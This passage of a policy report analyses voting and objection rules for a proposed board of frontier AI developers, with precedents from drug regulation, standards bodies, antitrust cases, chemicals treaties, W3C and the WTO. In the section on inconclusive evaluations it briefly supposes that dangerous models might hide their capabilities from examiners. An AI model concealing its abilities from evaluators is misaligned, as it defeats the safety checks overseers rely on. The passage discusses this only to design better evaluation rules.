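| If it fails, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee gives an opinion | 60 days |
| The company can ask for a re-examination and submit its grounds | 60 days from receiving the opinion |
| The committee re-examines its opinion | 60 days |
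| The Commission drafts a decision that binds every country | 15 days from receiving the final opinion |

In the meantime, countries that accept the assessment may authorise the medicine if the company asks them to. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the directive that would apply after a transition period, so these limits may change.

The objecting country has to give reasons good enough for experts to examine, but it doesn't have to prove that the medicine is dangerous. The company then has to satisfy the experts. An objector's duty under the model clause is very similar, and the medicines rule shows that governments can accept a duty to explain themselves on a matter as sensitive as public health.

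Two differences limit the comparison with the EU. An objecting EU regulator has already read the company's full file of trial results, whereas a rival developer may have seen only public information. A shared body should therefore expect less detail from an objector than the EU does, or give the objector's experts some access first. The EU's procedure can also take four months from the objection to the experts' first opinion, and eight with a re-examination. Unlike most new medicines, a frontier model may no longer be worth selling after eight months.

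### When the examiner can't tell

Some examinations will end without a clear answer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. The result depended so heavily on METR's choices of method that it was not a robust measurement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve what METR published about the evaluation.

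Using the earlier numbers for comparing the voting rules, a model that has drawn at least one objection has a 0.21 probability of being dangerous. An inconclusive report does not change that probability if safe and dangerous models are equally likely to produce one. The board should then allow the release only if releasing a dangerous model is less than about 3.8 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If dangerous models are twice as likely as safe ones to produce an inconclusive report, perhaps because they hide what they can do, the probability rises to 0.34 and the limit falls to 1.9.

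For any serious risk, an inconclusive report should count against a release. The model clause should treat it like a missing report and require four votes. Otherwise, a developer could gain by giving the examiner only enough access to write an inconclusive report.

If the examiner cannot reach a conclusion, it should also have to explain why. If the developer withheld data, the board can wait for it. If the objector refused to reveal the test behind its claim, the board has less reason to hold up the model, and three votes might be enough. If nobody knows how to test for the danger, more time won't help much, and members have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept.

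An inconclusive report on Proposal B changes less, because the majority needed for a pause doesn't depend on the report. A member who voted for a provisional pause while waiting for the facts may be reluctant to extend it without them. But the pause has an end date, so the board can use the remaining time for better tests and then vote again.

### An experiment on reviewers who must show evidence

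Requiring an examiner to produce evidence can also stop them from making things worse. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each task, a reviewer received a decision already made from seven options. The right choice was the best option for everyone among those that obeyed a fixed rule, such as a limit on the harm to one protected group.

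Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under the first, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original decision. Under the second, it did so only if a program confirmed that the reviewer had correctly documented that the original decision broke the fixed rule and the replacement did not.

On 96 tasks about choosing a policy, the reviewer with free authority turned 85 of the 96 correct decisions into incorrect ones with each of the two models. With the evidence requirement, all 96 stayed correct. The requirement prevented few improvements, because when the original decision was allowed but not the best, the reviewers found the best option in only 2 of 96 cases with one model and 6 of 96 with the other.

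On another 96 tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, the same requirement again protected every correct decision, including 57 that Qwen would have spoiled and 39 that Mistral would have. But these reviewers were good at improving decisions that were allowed but not the best, and the requirement blocked those improvements. It reduced the share of such cases that ended with the best option by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral. Among decisions that broke no rule, the requirement did more good than harm only if at least 46 per cent were already correct when Qwen was the reviewer, or 68 per cent when Mistral was.

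Part of this result follows from the set-up, as Ali acknowledges, because a reviewer who may change only decisions that break a rule can't spoil a correct one. The experiment measured how much damage the reviewers would otherwise have done and how many improvements the requirement prevented.

Ali also tried simply telling reviewers that they could keep the decision, replace it or pass it on to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but also left 19 of 48 rule-breaking ones in place. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones. Neither model ever passed a case on, so giving examiners that option evidently doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

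These results are only suggestive for human bodies. The experiments used two small models, far from the frontier, which chose from short tables, and a program could check their answers. Nobody can check a decision on Proposal A that way. Human experts would probably not overturn nine out of ten correct decisions, and the models had no employer, reputation or rival that could influence their decisions. One model also wrote all the reviews in a run, so its mistakes may have been closely related.

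The trade-off itself should also apply to AI safety bodies. An examiner who may only confirm or dismiss a specific danger can't easily ruin a sound proposal, but also can't make a mediocre one good, for example by suggesting that the developer release the model in Proposal A to hospitals and universities first. Ali proposes, but doesn't test, a mixed design in which the reviewer acts alone on violations that anyone can verify and sends every other improvement to a vote. On the board of five, the examiner might be able to suspend a release that clearly broke an agreed limit, while other suggestions would go to the members as advice.

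## Can a rival use an objection as a weapon?

Requiring evidence restrains careless examiners much more than it restrains dishonest objectors. On a board of AI developers, the other members judging a company's model are all its competitors. A rival that objects to a release can profit even if the examiner finds nothing wrong.

### What a 60-day hold is worth

Suppose the developer in Proposal A would earn $3 billion by releasing its new model today, and that this figure falls evenly to zero over 180 days, as in the earlier example. A rival objects even though it knows of no danger. The examination and vote take 60 days, slightly more than the maximum under the model clause, so the developer loses $1 billion.

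If half of that money goes to the other four members, and the objector makes 40 per cent of those four members' combined sales, the objector gains $200 million. Preparing the objection might cost $5 million in staff and legal time.

Even a perfect examiner would not remove most of the objector's gain. If the examiner wrongly confirms a danger one time in ten, and the board then blocks the model permanently, the objector's expected gain rises by $40 million. A perfect examiner would remove that $40 million but leave the $200 million the objector earns during the examination.

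An open veto would be worth $600 million to the same rival, because it could keep the model off the market permanently. But a request for an examination is less likely to provoke retaliation. The other three rivals would also share $300 million from the delay without doing anything, so the developer can't count on them to end it early.

The objector might use the 60 days to launch its own model first. Its salespeople could tell customers that the competing model was under a safety review. If the examiner's report goes to every member, as it does under the model clause, the objector may also learn something about how its rival's model works.

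A developer can benefit from delay under Proposal B too. If it is 50 days from finishing a training run, it can object to the pause and finish the run before its objection is rejected, unless three members vote for a provisional pause.

Drug companies have used safety petitions to the US Food and Drug Administration to try to delay competitors' cheaper copies of their drugs. Since 2007, the agency may not delay approval because of such a petition unless it decides a delay is necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must also certify when they learned the information they are reporting and who is paying them.

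### The competitor who wrote the question

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court described how one company used a standards body's safety advice against a rival. The society, ASME, published an advisory boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a dry boiler can explode.

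McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel's version had a short time delay, so surging water would not trigger it needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. McDonnell & Miller sent it under another executive's name.

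ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer it alone by treating the reply as unofficial. Hardin wrote that a time delay left no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it. Hardin's reasoning was poor, because a device mounted high enough could allow for the delay and still cut off the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

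Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and complained. In June 1972, more than 13 months after the first reply, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. But at James's suggestion, ASME also included a warning about them, and customers remained wary. ASME investigated in 1974 and decided that its officials had acted properly. James's role became public only in 1975, through testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it had to sell everything except the lawsuit for salvage value.

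McDonnell & Miller and the insurance company that employed Hardin settled for a total of $800,000. ASME continued the case and lost in the Supreme Court, six votes to three. The majority held ASME responsible for people who appeared to speak for it, even if it had not approved their conduct. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, ASME could escape liability by staying ignorant. The dissenters feared that the threat of triple damages might make bodies like ASME stop answering safety questions. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million. It had also begun to publish technical inquiries and its answers to them, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct a few answers.

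An official-looking doubt damaged Hydrolevel even though nobody barred its device from sale, and the later correction did not undo the damage. Under a referral rule, the objector should therefore have no part in wording the examiner's question or answering it, and the board should tell everyone who heard about the objection if it is dismissed. A committee vote did not protect Hydrolevel, because the subcommittee confirmed part of Hardin's answer while James was its chairman. An open veto would have let James block the device without a letter.

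The decision leaves room for honest safety concerns. The Supreme Court stressed that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations.

### The steel companies that packed a meeting

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the abuse happened at the vote instead. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include companies, insurers and firefighters, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing that too. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

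Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube had complied with the letter of the rules, and the association's directors rejected Indian Head's appeal.

A jury found Allied Tube liable. The company claimed the immunity that US law gives companies when they lobby the government, but the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a private association whose members had financial reasons to restrict competition. Following the association's rules was not enough, because an association needs safeguards that stop such members from biasing its decisions. The Court added that companies could still argue from accurate scientific evidence before a nonpartisan body.

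The steel companies' case against plastic conduit had some scientific basis, since researchers had reason to worry that it might give off toxic fumes during fires in tall buildings. A company can have a selfish motive for raising a sound concern, so a board that rejected every objection with a selfish motive would reject some sound ones.

On a board of five AI developers, the proposer's rivals already hold four of the five votes. Under the model clause, any three of them could vote down a release that the examiner had cleared. The board could prevent this by letting a release go ahead without a vote once the examiner has dismissed every objection, though the examiner's mistakes would then be final. This would not work with an open veto, because one rival could block the release whatever the panel found.

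### When could blocking a release break the law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a coordinated pause a hard case, because a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output. Proposal B is open to this charge. OpenAI's charter might be too, because it commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to start assisting it. Stopping alone would not be an agreement, but the other project would presumably have to agree to be helped.

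Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also discusses price fixing, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop useful cooperation. In the later article, Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to extend these protections to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review. The 90-day pause in the model clause could probably meet those conditions, but an open veto over releases could not, because the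 member using it never has to identify a risk.

Proposal A could also lead to an unlawful boycott, in which competitors jointly shut a company out of something it needs. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner after tests that competitors had influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that not every such exclusion is automatically illegal, and considered whether the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed.

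By that reasoning, a joint refusal to allow a release would be riskiest if the members dominated the market, decided without an outside finding, and cut off computing power or distribution to punish a developer that went ahead. It would be easier to defend if an independent examiner had confirmed a specific danger under published criteria and the refusal ended once the developer fixed the problem. A veto cast by one company is not exempt, because the company gets that power from an agreement among all five.

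Even a sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' views, argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

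Developers who justify a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They would have a stronger case for a product test that helps customers choose AI they can trust, because better information can improve competition.

### Officials refuse an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety work. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that regulation plus an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was concerned that large developers would use safety rules to keep competitors out.

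The Justice Department was more open to discussion. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said it was considering updating government guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. He offered any frontier developer a meeting but said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

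The 2014 cyberattack guidance covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack. According to Mondaq, the guidance would not necessarily cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development. The guidance would therefore help an objector who wanted to warn the board about a flaw, but it would offer little protection to a board that voted to keep a model off the market.

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* (aicentral). In a 3 December memo on corporate use of AI, the Justice Department said it would not be a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

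Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The five developers could submit their whole decision rule for review before adopting it.

A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone but object to a joint decision, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable.

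Much of the alleged coordination consists of public replies to Amodei's essay, all on the same day. This looks like weak evidence, because chief executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. If a board voted for Proposal B, future plaintiffs would have a written record of an agreement, which is much stronger evidence.

### Cohere's accusation and the labs' answer

Cohere chief executive Aidan Gomez accused American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, but he agrees that AI needs guardrails. In a 13 September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect.

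The concern that a rival could use an objection as a weapon is somewhat plausible. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also worry that an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

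According to Perfil, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, defended the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind by pointing to aviation, where companies have long helped one another with safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin such work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least make them possible.

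Aviation is a good precedent for sharing warnings but a poor one for Proposal A. Government regulators certify new Airbus aircraft, and Boeing has no vote. The labs also have not said what vote, if any, smaller developers would have, so Gomez's main question remains open. Still, "cartel" goes further than the public evidence. The planned Standards Authority has no published decision rule, and nobody has shown that it kept a competitor's model off the market.

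### Do the safeguards also silence honest objectors?

Written reasons give the examiner something to check and leave evidence if the objector is lying. The board could also borrow from the drug rules and require objectors to state when they learned of the danger, so that a rival can't hold its objection until launch week. Both measures are worth adopting, but McDonnell & Miller's letter was in writing too, and it sounded technical. Having to write down its reasons may also deter a company with a real but uncertain concern, if its lawyers fear that the document will be used against it in a lawsuit.

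Recusal would stop members with an interest in a decision from voting on it. *Standards and anti competitive behavior: the Hydrolevel case* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) recommends a balance of interested parties who fully disclose their interests. Five rival developers have no such balance, and if every competitor of the proposer recused itself, only the proposer would be left to vote.

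A narrower rule could exclude only the proposer and the objector from the vote, and let two of the remaining three members approve a release. The objector would no longer judge its own complaint, though the other three might still profit from the delay. The rule could also discourage an honest developer from objecting, because a developer that stayed silent could keep its vote and use it to vote no. An objector should therefore remain free to give evidence. Independent board members, as in Thomas's design, would work better than having rivals take turns abstaining.

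The model clause stops a member from objecting twice on the same grounds without new evidence, but this limit applies to each member separately. Four rivals could hold up a release for 228 days if each found a new reason to object and the board examined their objections one after another. The board should examine all objections together and allow one hold per release.

Such a limit could discourage a company that discovers a danger on day 50, when the examiner has nearly finished, from reporting it. The examiner should be able to extend the hold for new evidence it finds credible, without restarting the process.

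Penalizing baseless objections is hard to do at the right amount, though it sounds fair. In the 60-day example, the dishonest rival makes $195 million after expenses. If the examiner can prove bad faith in only a quarter of such cases, the penalty has to exceed $780 million to remove the incentive. Almost no company would risk a penalty that large to raise an honest suspicion.

Charging every objector who loses would be worse. In the earlier example, members object only because of their test results, yet the examiner would still dismiss 73 per cent of referrals because most of the models are safe. The board should penalise only members who knew their objection was false or had no basis for it. Even then, a penalty that Google would barely notice could deter a small developer from objecting.

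A shorter hold works better, because each day is worth about $3.3 million to the objector. The hold could end after 10 days unless the examiner had found a credible reason to extend it, and the examination would continue either way. The dishonest rival would then make about $28 million after expenses, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $113 million. But a danger that takes three weeks to reproduce could reach the public before the examiner confirmed it, so the board should not use this shortcut for irreversible releases.

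The developer could also go to court. If it proved an unlawful agreement, it could recover three times its $1 billion loss, so even a 7 per cent chance of losing the case would outweigh the objector's gain. But an honest objector could face the same lawsuit and might not trust a jury to recognise its good faith.

Confidentiality can prevent a rival from using an objection to obtain trade secrets or frighten customers. Only the examiner would see the model's technical details, and members would agree not to mention a pending objection in their marketing. But secrecy also protected James, whose part in the ASME letter stayed hidden for almost four years. The developer needs to know at least the substance of the objection to answer it, and the board should publish a summary afterwards. A broad ban on discussing objections would also stop employees from warning the public, so the ban should cover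 only sales and marketing.

Published criteria make it harder to invent a new standard for a rival's model, and they would help the board defend itself in court. The criteria also need to apply equally to the members' own models, including ones already on sale. Otherwise the five companies could write a test that their existing products never have to pass.

Like a strict admissibility test, fixed criteria could shut out honest objections about unforeseen dangers. The board could let the examiner consider these objections under a general clause for serious new risks, but a dishonest rival would quickly use the same clause. One compromise is to let any member raise a new kind of risk at any time, but to delay the release only if the examiner finds the evidence credible.

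## How have these rules worked in comparable bodies?

No AI safety body has a public record of settling disputes between its members, so the best evidence from practice comes from other fields. Two treaties on hazardous chemicals come closest to a controlled comparison. They have many of the same members and similar expert committees, but one requires consensus for the final decision and the other allows a vote.

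### Two treaties that differ in the last step

The Rotterdam Convention covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Once its parties (the countries that have joined) list a chemical in Annex III, importing countries decide whether to accept it, and exporting countries have to respect their decisions, so listing a chemical does not in itself ban it. The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment and travel long distances. When its parties list a chemical in Annex A, they have to stop making and using it, except where they have agreed on exemptions. Both treaties entered into force in 2004.

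Under each treaty, a committee of government-appointed experts examines a proposal before the parties decide. Rotterdam's committee usually checks whether countries in two regions have restricted the chemical for reasons that meet the treaty's criteria. Stockholm's committee studies the chemical itself: it screens the chemical, assesses its risk, and then considers how countries could control or replace it.

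After the committee recommends a listing, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention can adopt it only by consensus, so one country can block it. The parties to the Stockholm Convention must also seek consensus, but as a last resort they can list a chemical with three-quarters of the votes cast, according to the convention's *Amendments*. A proposed listing under either treaty is a restriction proposal, like Proposal B, so trade in the chemical continues if the parties adopt nothing.

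### Asbestos under the consensus rule

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that it met all the criteria for listing, but a few countries have blocked the listing ever since. The table draws on Insurance Journal (2011), Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* and the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*.

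| Meeting | Countries that opposed listing chrysotile |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam and possibly others |
| 2017 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India, Syria |
| 2023 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India, Pakistan |

Six of the 167 parties opposed the listing at the latest meeting, in spring 2025, and it went onto the next meeting's agenda, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

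The objectors have changed over time. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, a year after its asbestos mines stopped production, but the listing stayed blocked because any one of the remaining objectors could still veto it. Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts this, since removing one country's veto changes nothing while another country with similar aims still has one.

The parties do sometimes reach consensus. In 2025 they listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, after the countries that used them stopped objecting. The EU and the Latin American countries complained that this had taken ten years. The parties did not agree to list the other eight chemicals on the agenda, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes this almost entirely to countries that produce them.

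The consensus rule also let objectors avoid debate. In 2025, the opponents of listing the weedkiller acetochlor objected even to discussing it further in a smaller group. An objector may also dispute the science without anyone having to check the claim. One argument against listing chrysotile at the 2023 meeting was that it posed no significant risk to workers' health, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 May 2023* (2023).

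### Pentachlorophenol under the voting rule

In May 2015, the parties to the Stockholm Convention used their voting rule to decide whether to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. The expert committee had recommended listing it, but India questioned the committee's methods and conclusions. On the last scheduled day, India proposed allowing one form of the chemical in fibreboard and particle board for at least ten years. The EU and the African countries rejected this as a last-minute proposal.

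Switzerland then argued that the parties had exhausted every effort to reach consensus and asked for a vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the parties voted 91 to 1, with 8 abstentions, to hold one. They listed the chemical by 90 votes to 2, again with 8 abstentions. A total of 69 of the 92 votes cast would have been enough.

The majority had already compromised. The EU, Switzerland and South Korea had preferred a ban without exemptions, but the adopted text allowed the chemical in utility poles and their crossarms. A voting rule can therefore still encourage negotiation, because supporters need a broad majority and prefer to avoid a vote.

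Some countries disliked the vote even though the rules allowed it. China warned against making voting a habit. According to the Stockholm Convention's official report of the meeting, one country abstained because nobody had established how many parties were present, so it could not tell whether the proposal had the required majority. Antigua and Barbuda's representative sympathized more with the majority, saying that dissent without adequate reasons was "not good enough". A shared safety body could avoid the abstaining country's complaint by counting the members present before it votes, which is much easier with five companies than with more than a hundred countries.

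At the same meeting, the parties split another dispute in two. The committee had recommended banning the industrial chemical hexachlorobutadiene and limiting the amounts that factories release by accident. After one country presented new information about controlling these releases, the parties adopted the ban and sent the question of releases back to the committee. They agreed on that part in 2017. A board of AI developers could do the same with Proposal B by starting the undisputed parts of a pause while an examiner looks at the rest.

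### How much of the difference comes from the rule?

The best single comparison of the two treaties is chlorpyrifos, a widely used pesticide that came before both during the same two weeks in 2025. Stockholm's parties agreed to eliminate it, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Days later, Rotterdam's parties could not agree to list it, a weaker measure that would have required only that countries share information and respect one another's import decisions. Russia objected that the chemical did not meet the criteria.

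The possibility of a vote probably helped. A country that expects to lose a vote has a reason to ask for an exemption instead of blocking the whole proposal. Under Rotterdam's rule, a country has less reason to compromise. But the treaties differ in several other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the voting rule mattered.

The Stockholm Convention lets a country opt out of a new listing by notifying the treaty's depositary. Some countries can also declare in advance that a new listing will bind them only if they ratify it. An outvoted country therefore loses less than it would under Rotterdam, where a new listing applies to every party. Without these options, Stockholm's members might never have accepted a three-quarters vote.

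The chemicals differ too. Stockholm began with 12 pollutants that most countries had already largely stopped making, whereas chrysotile still supports mines and factories. This difference explains less about Stockholm's recent listings, because chlorpyrifos and some of the industrial chemicals its parties have banned were still in wide use. Stockholm, unlike Rotterdam, also has a fund to help poorer countries comply.

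Some countries also have less confidence in Rotterdam's committee. Brazil argues that the committee bases its recommendations on national decisions that "clearly lack in quality". Argentina says private certification schemes treat a Rotterdam listing as a ban, which would make it harder for its farmers to sell their crops. Observers doubt this, because the main schemes had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. If Brazil is right, better examination might resolve some disputes without changing the voting rule. It would probably do little to resolve the dispute over chrysotile, since the parties agreed long ago that chrysotile met the criteria.

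The Stockholm Convention's parties can vote on chemicals but have never agreed to allow votes on most other matters of substance. At their first meeting, in 2005, they discussed a system for dealing with countries that break the rules, but they did not agree on one until 2023. Comparing this decision with those on chemicals holds the treaty and its members constant, but the delay may simply be because countries dislike supervision more than bans on particular chemicals.

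There is fairly strong evidence that a fallback vote helps resolve disputes. Under both the Stockholm and Rotterdam treaties, members raised concerns and experts tested them, but only Stockholm has had a reliable way to resolve disputes. After 19 years, the Rotterdam parties have still not decided whether exporters of chrysotile need the importing country's consent.

### Members who tried to replace a consensus rule

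Several groups of countries have tried to change Rotterdam's rule. In 2016, twelve African countries proposed amending the article on how the parties change the treaty's annexes, but they withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a different solution in 2022, a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the parties could not agree to list. Countries that ratified the change could list a chemical there by a three-quarters vote without binding the others, according to the Rotterdam Convention (2023) brochure on the proposal. This resembles the EU's procedure for criminal law, which lets willing states go ahead without the objector.

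Creating the annex itself required a three-quarters majority. Russia twice challenged the decision to hold a vote and lost both times. The challenges took several hours because each needed its own secret ballot. The proposal then needed 99 of 132 votes and received 92, or 70 per cent, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023).

In 2025 Kazakhstan, one of the countries that oppose listing chrysotile, proposed removing items from the agenda if the parties had not completed them after three regular meetings. Under this rule, a country could have permanently removed a proposal by blocking it three times. Kazakhstan withdrew the idea after a debate.

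A consensus rule is evidently hard to remove once some members benefit from it. Five AI developers would find it even harder if any rule change needed approval from all five. If an open veto is the only starting rule they can agree on, they should give it an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new agreement.

### How the web consortium judges objections

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, uses a referral rule to handle objections from its members, which include the competing browser makers Google, Apple and Mozilla. A member that opposes a standard can file a formal objection with its reasons. W3C's staff first look for a compromise. If that fails, someone other than the objector decides whether to uphold the objection.

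In 2021 a W3C working group finished a standard for Decentralized Identifiers, which people and organisations can create and control themselves instead of getting an identity from a company or government. The standard defined a common format but left how to create and look up identifiers to other specifications. An open letter by a supporter, which Vescent quotes, counted 40 members in favour. Google, Apple and Mozilla objected.

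The three companies had a substantial argument. Dozens of groups were inventing their own methods, and a common format would be of little use if systems using different methods could not work together. Mozilla also objected to methods that relied on blockchains that use a lot of energy. In September 2021 Sporny, an editor of the standard, replied to the three companies before a meeting whose agenda covered the state of the methods and whether those methods worked together.

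Supporters of the standard were angry about the timing. According to Biometric Update's *Decentralized identifiers 1.0 are now a W3C standard*, the three companies had rarely taken part in the working group and had not raised these points there. The criticism is a little unfair to Mozilla. Philippe (2022) acknowledged in *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* that when members reviewed the plan for the working group in 2019, Google did not respond and Apple abstained, but Mozilla objected informally and said it lacked the time to argue its case.

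Mediation failed, so W3C's acting Director asked for advice from a new council that W3C was still trying out. The council combined two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The open letter, also quoted by Hardman, complained that Google, Apple and Mozilla had people on the council and could help judge their own objections. Sporny (2022) told the standard's supporters in May that the council had passed the decision back to the Director. A decision due that month slipped to June because the people preparing it had too much other work.

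According to W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022), the Director overruled all three objections on 30 June 2022 after considering the views of the objectors, the working group and the Technical Architecture Group. IOG's *Advancing digital identity through DID core specification* quotes part of the reasoning, which was that holding back the standard would weaken the motivation for further work. The Director also asked the working group to standardise some methods next, so the objectors still influenced the work that followed.

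The three companies raised their concerns, though late. The examination of those concerns relied mainly on argument, because nobody could yet measure how well future methods would work together. The Director resolved the dispute, and the standard took effect in July. Under an open veto, any one of them could have stopped a standard that 40 members wanted.

W3C made the council a permanent part of its process in 2023. In June 2026 a council considered an objection to a standard for digital credentials, such as driving licences on a phone. The standard relied on an ISO document that is not free. The council agreed that this raised serious concerns but overruled the objection, making an exception to W3C's usual preference for freely available documents, and W3C published the reasons (W3C, 2026). A developer that loses a dispute on an AI board may accept the result more readily if the board acknowledges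 that the developer's concern was legitimate.

Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Developers could have used Decentralized Identifiers without W3C's approval, whereas a refusal of Proposal A keeps a model off the market. The decision also took more than nine months, counting from preparation for the first meeting, or about five times the 57-day maximum in the model clause.

### The trade organization's two opposite rules

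The World Trade Organization (WTO) has one rule that makes a veto almost impossible and another that gives every member a veto. When one country complains about another's trade policy, a panel usually examines the case and writes a report. The members adopt the report unless all of them agree to reject it. Since that would include the country that won, adoption is practically automatic. This rule, known as negative consensus, dates from 1995. Before then, adoption needed ordinary consensus, so the losing country could block a ruling against itself.

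A country that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body. This body is supposed to have seven judges, three of whom hear each case, but appointing a judge requires ordinary consensus. The United States objected that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines, and began blocking appointments. From 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a new appeal. That judge's term ended a year later.

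The United States' refusal to approve appointments of appeal judges also damaged the negative consensus rule, because members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A losing country can appeal to a body that has no judges, and the case then never ends. This gives every losing country something close to a veto over rulings against it. Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* finds that countries have appealed most panel reports "into the void" in this way.

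In February 2026 the United States lost a case about some of its clean energy tax credits and appealed to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because the United States blocks appointments to it. The United States filed the appeal on the same day that it again refused to fill the vacancies, according to Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

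The dispute continued under the Biden administration, which kept the policy and wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of a wider reform (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). In October 2025, the United States blocked, for the 91st time, a proposal from 130 members to start filling the vacancies (Knolle 2025, *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*). In April 2026, the US Trade Representative's office repeated that its fundamental concerns remained unaddressed (USTR 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*). By 23 June 2026, the United States had blocked the proposal 98 times (Kanth 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

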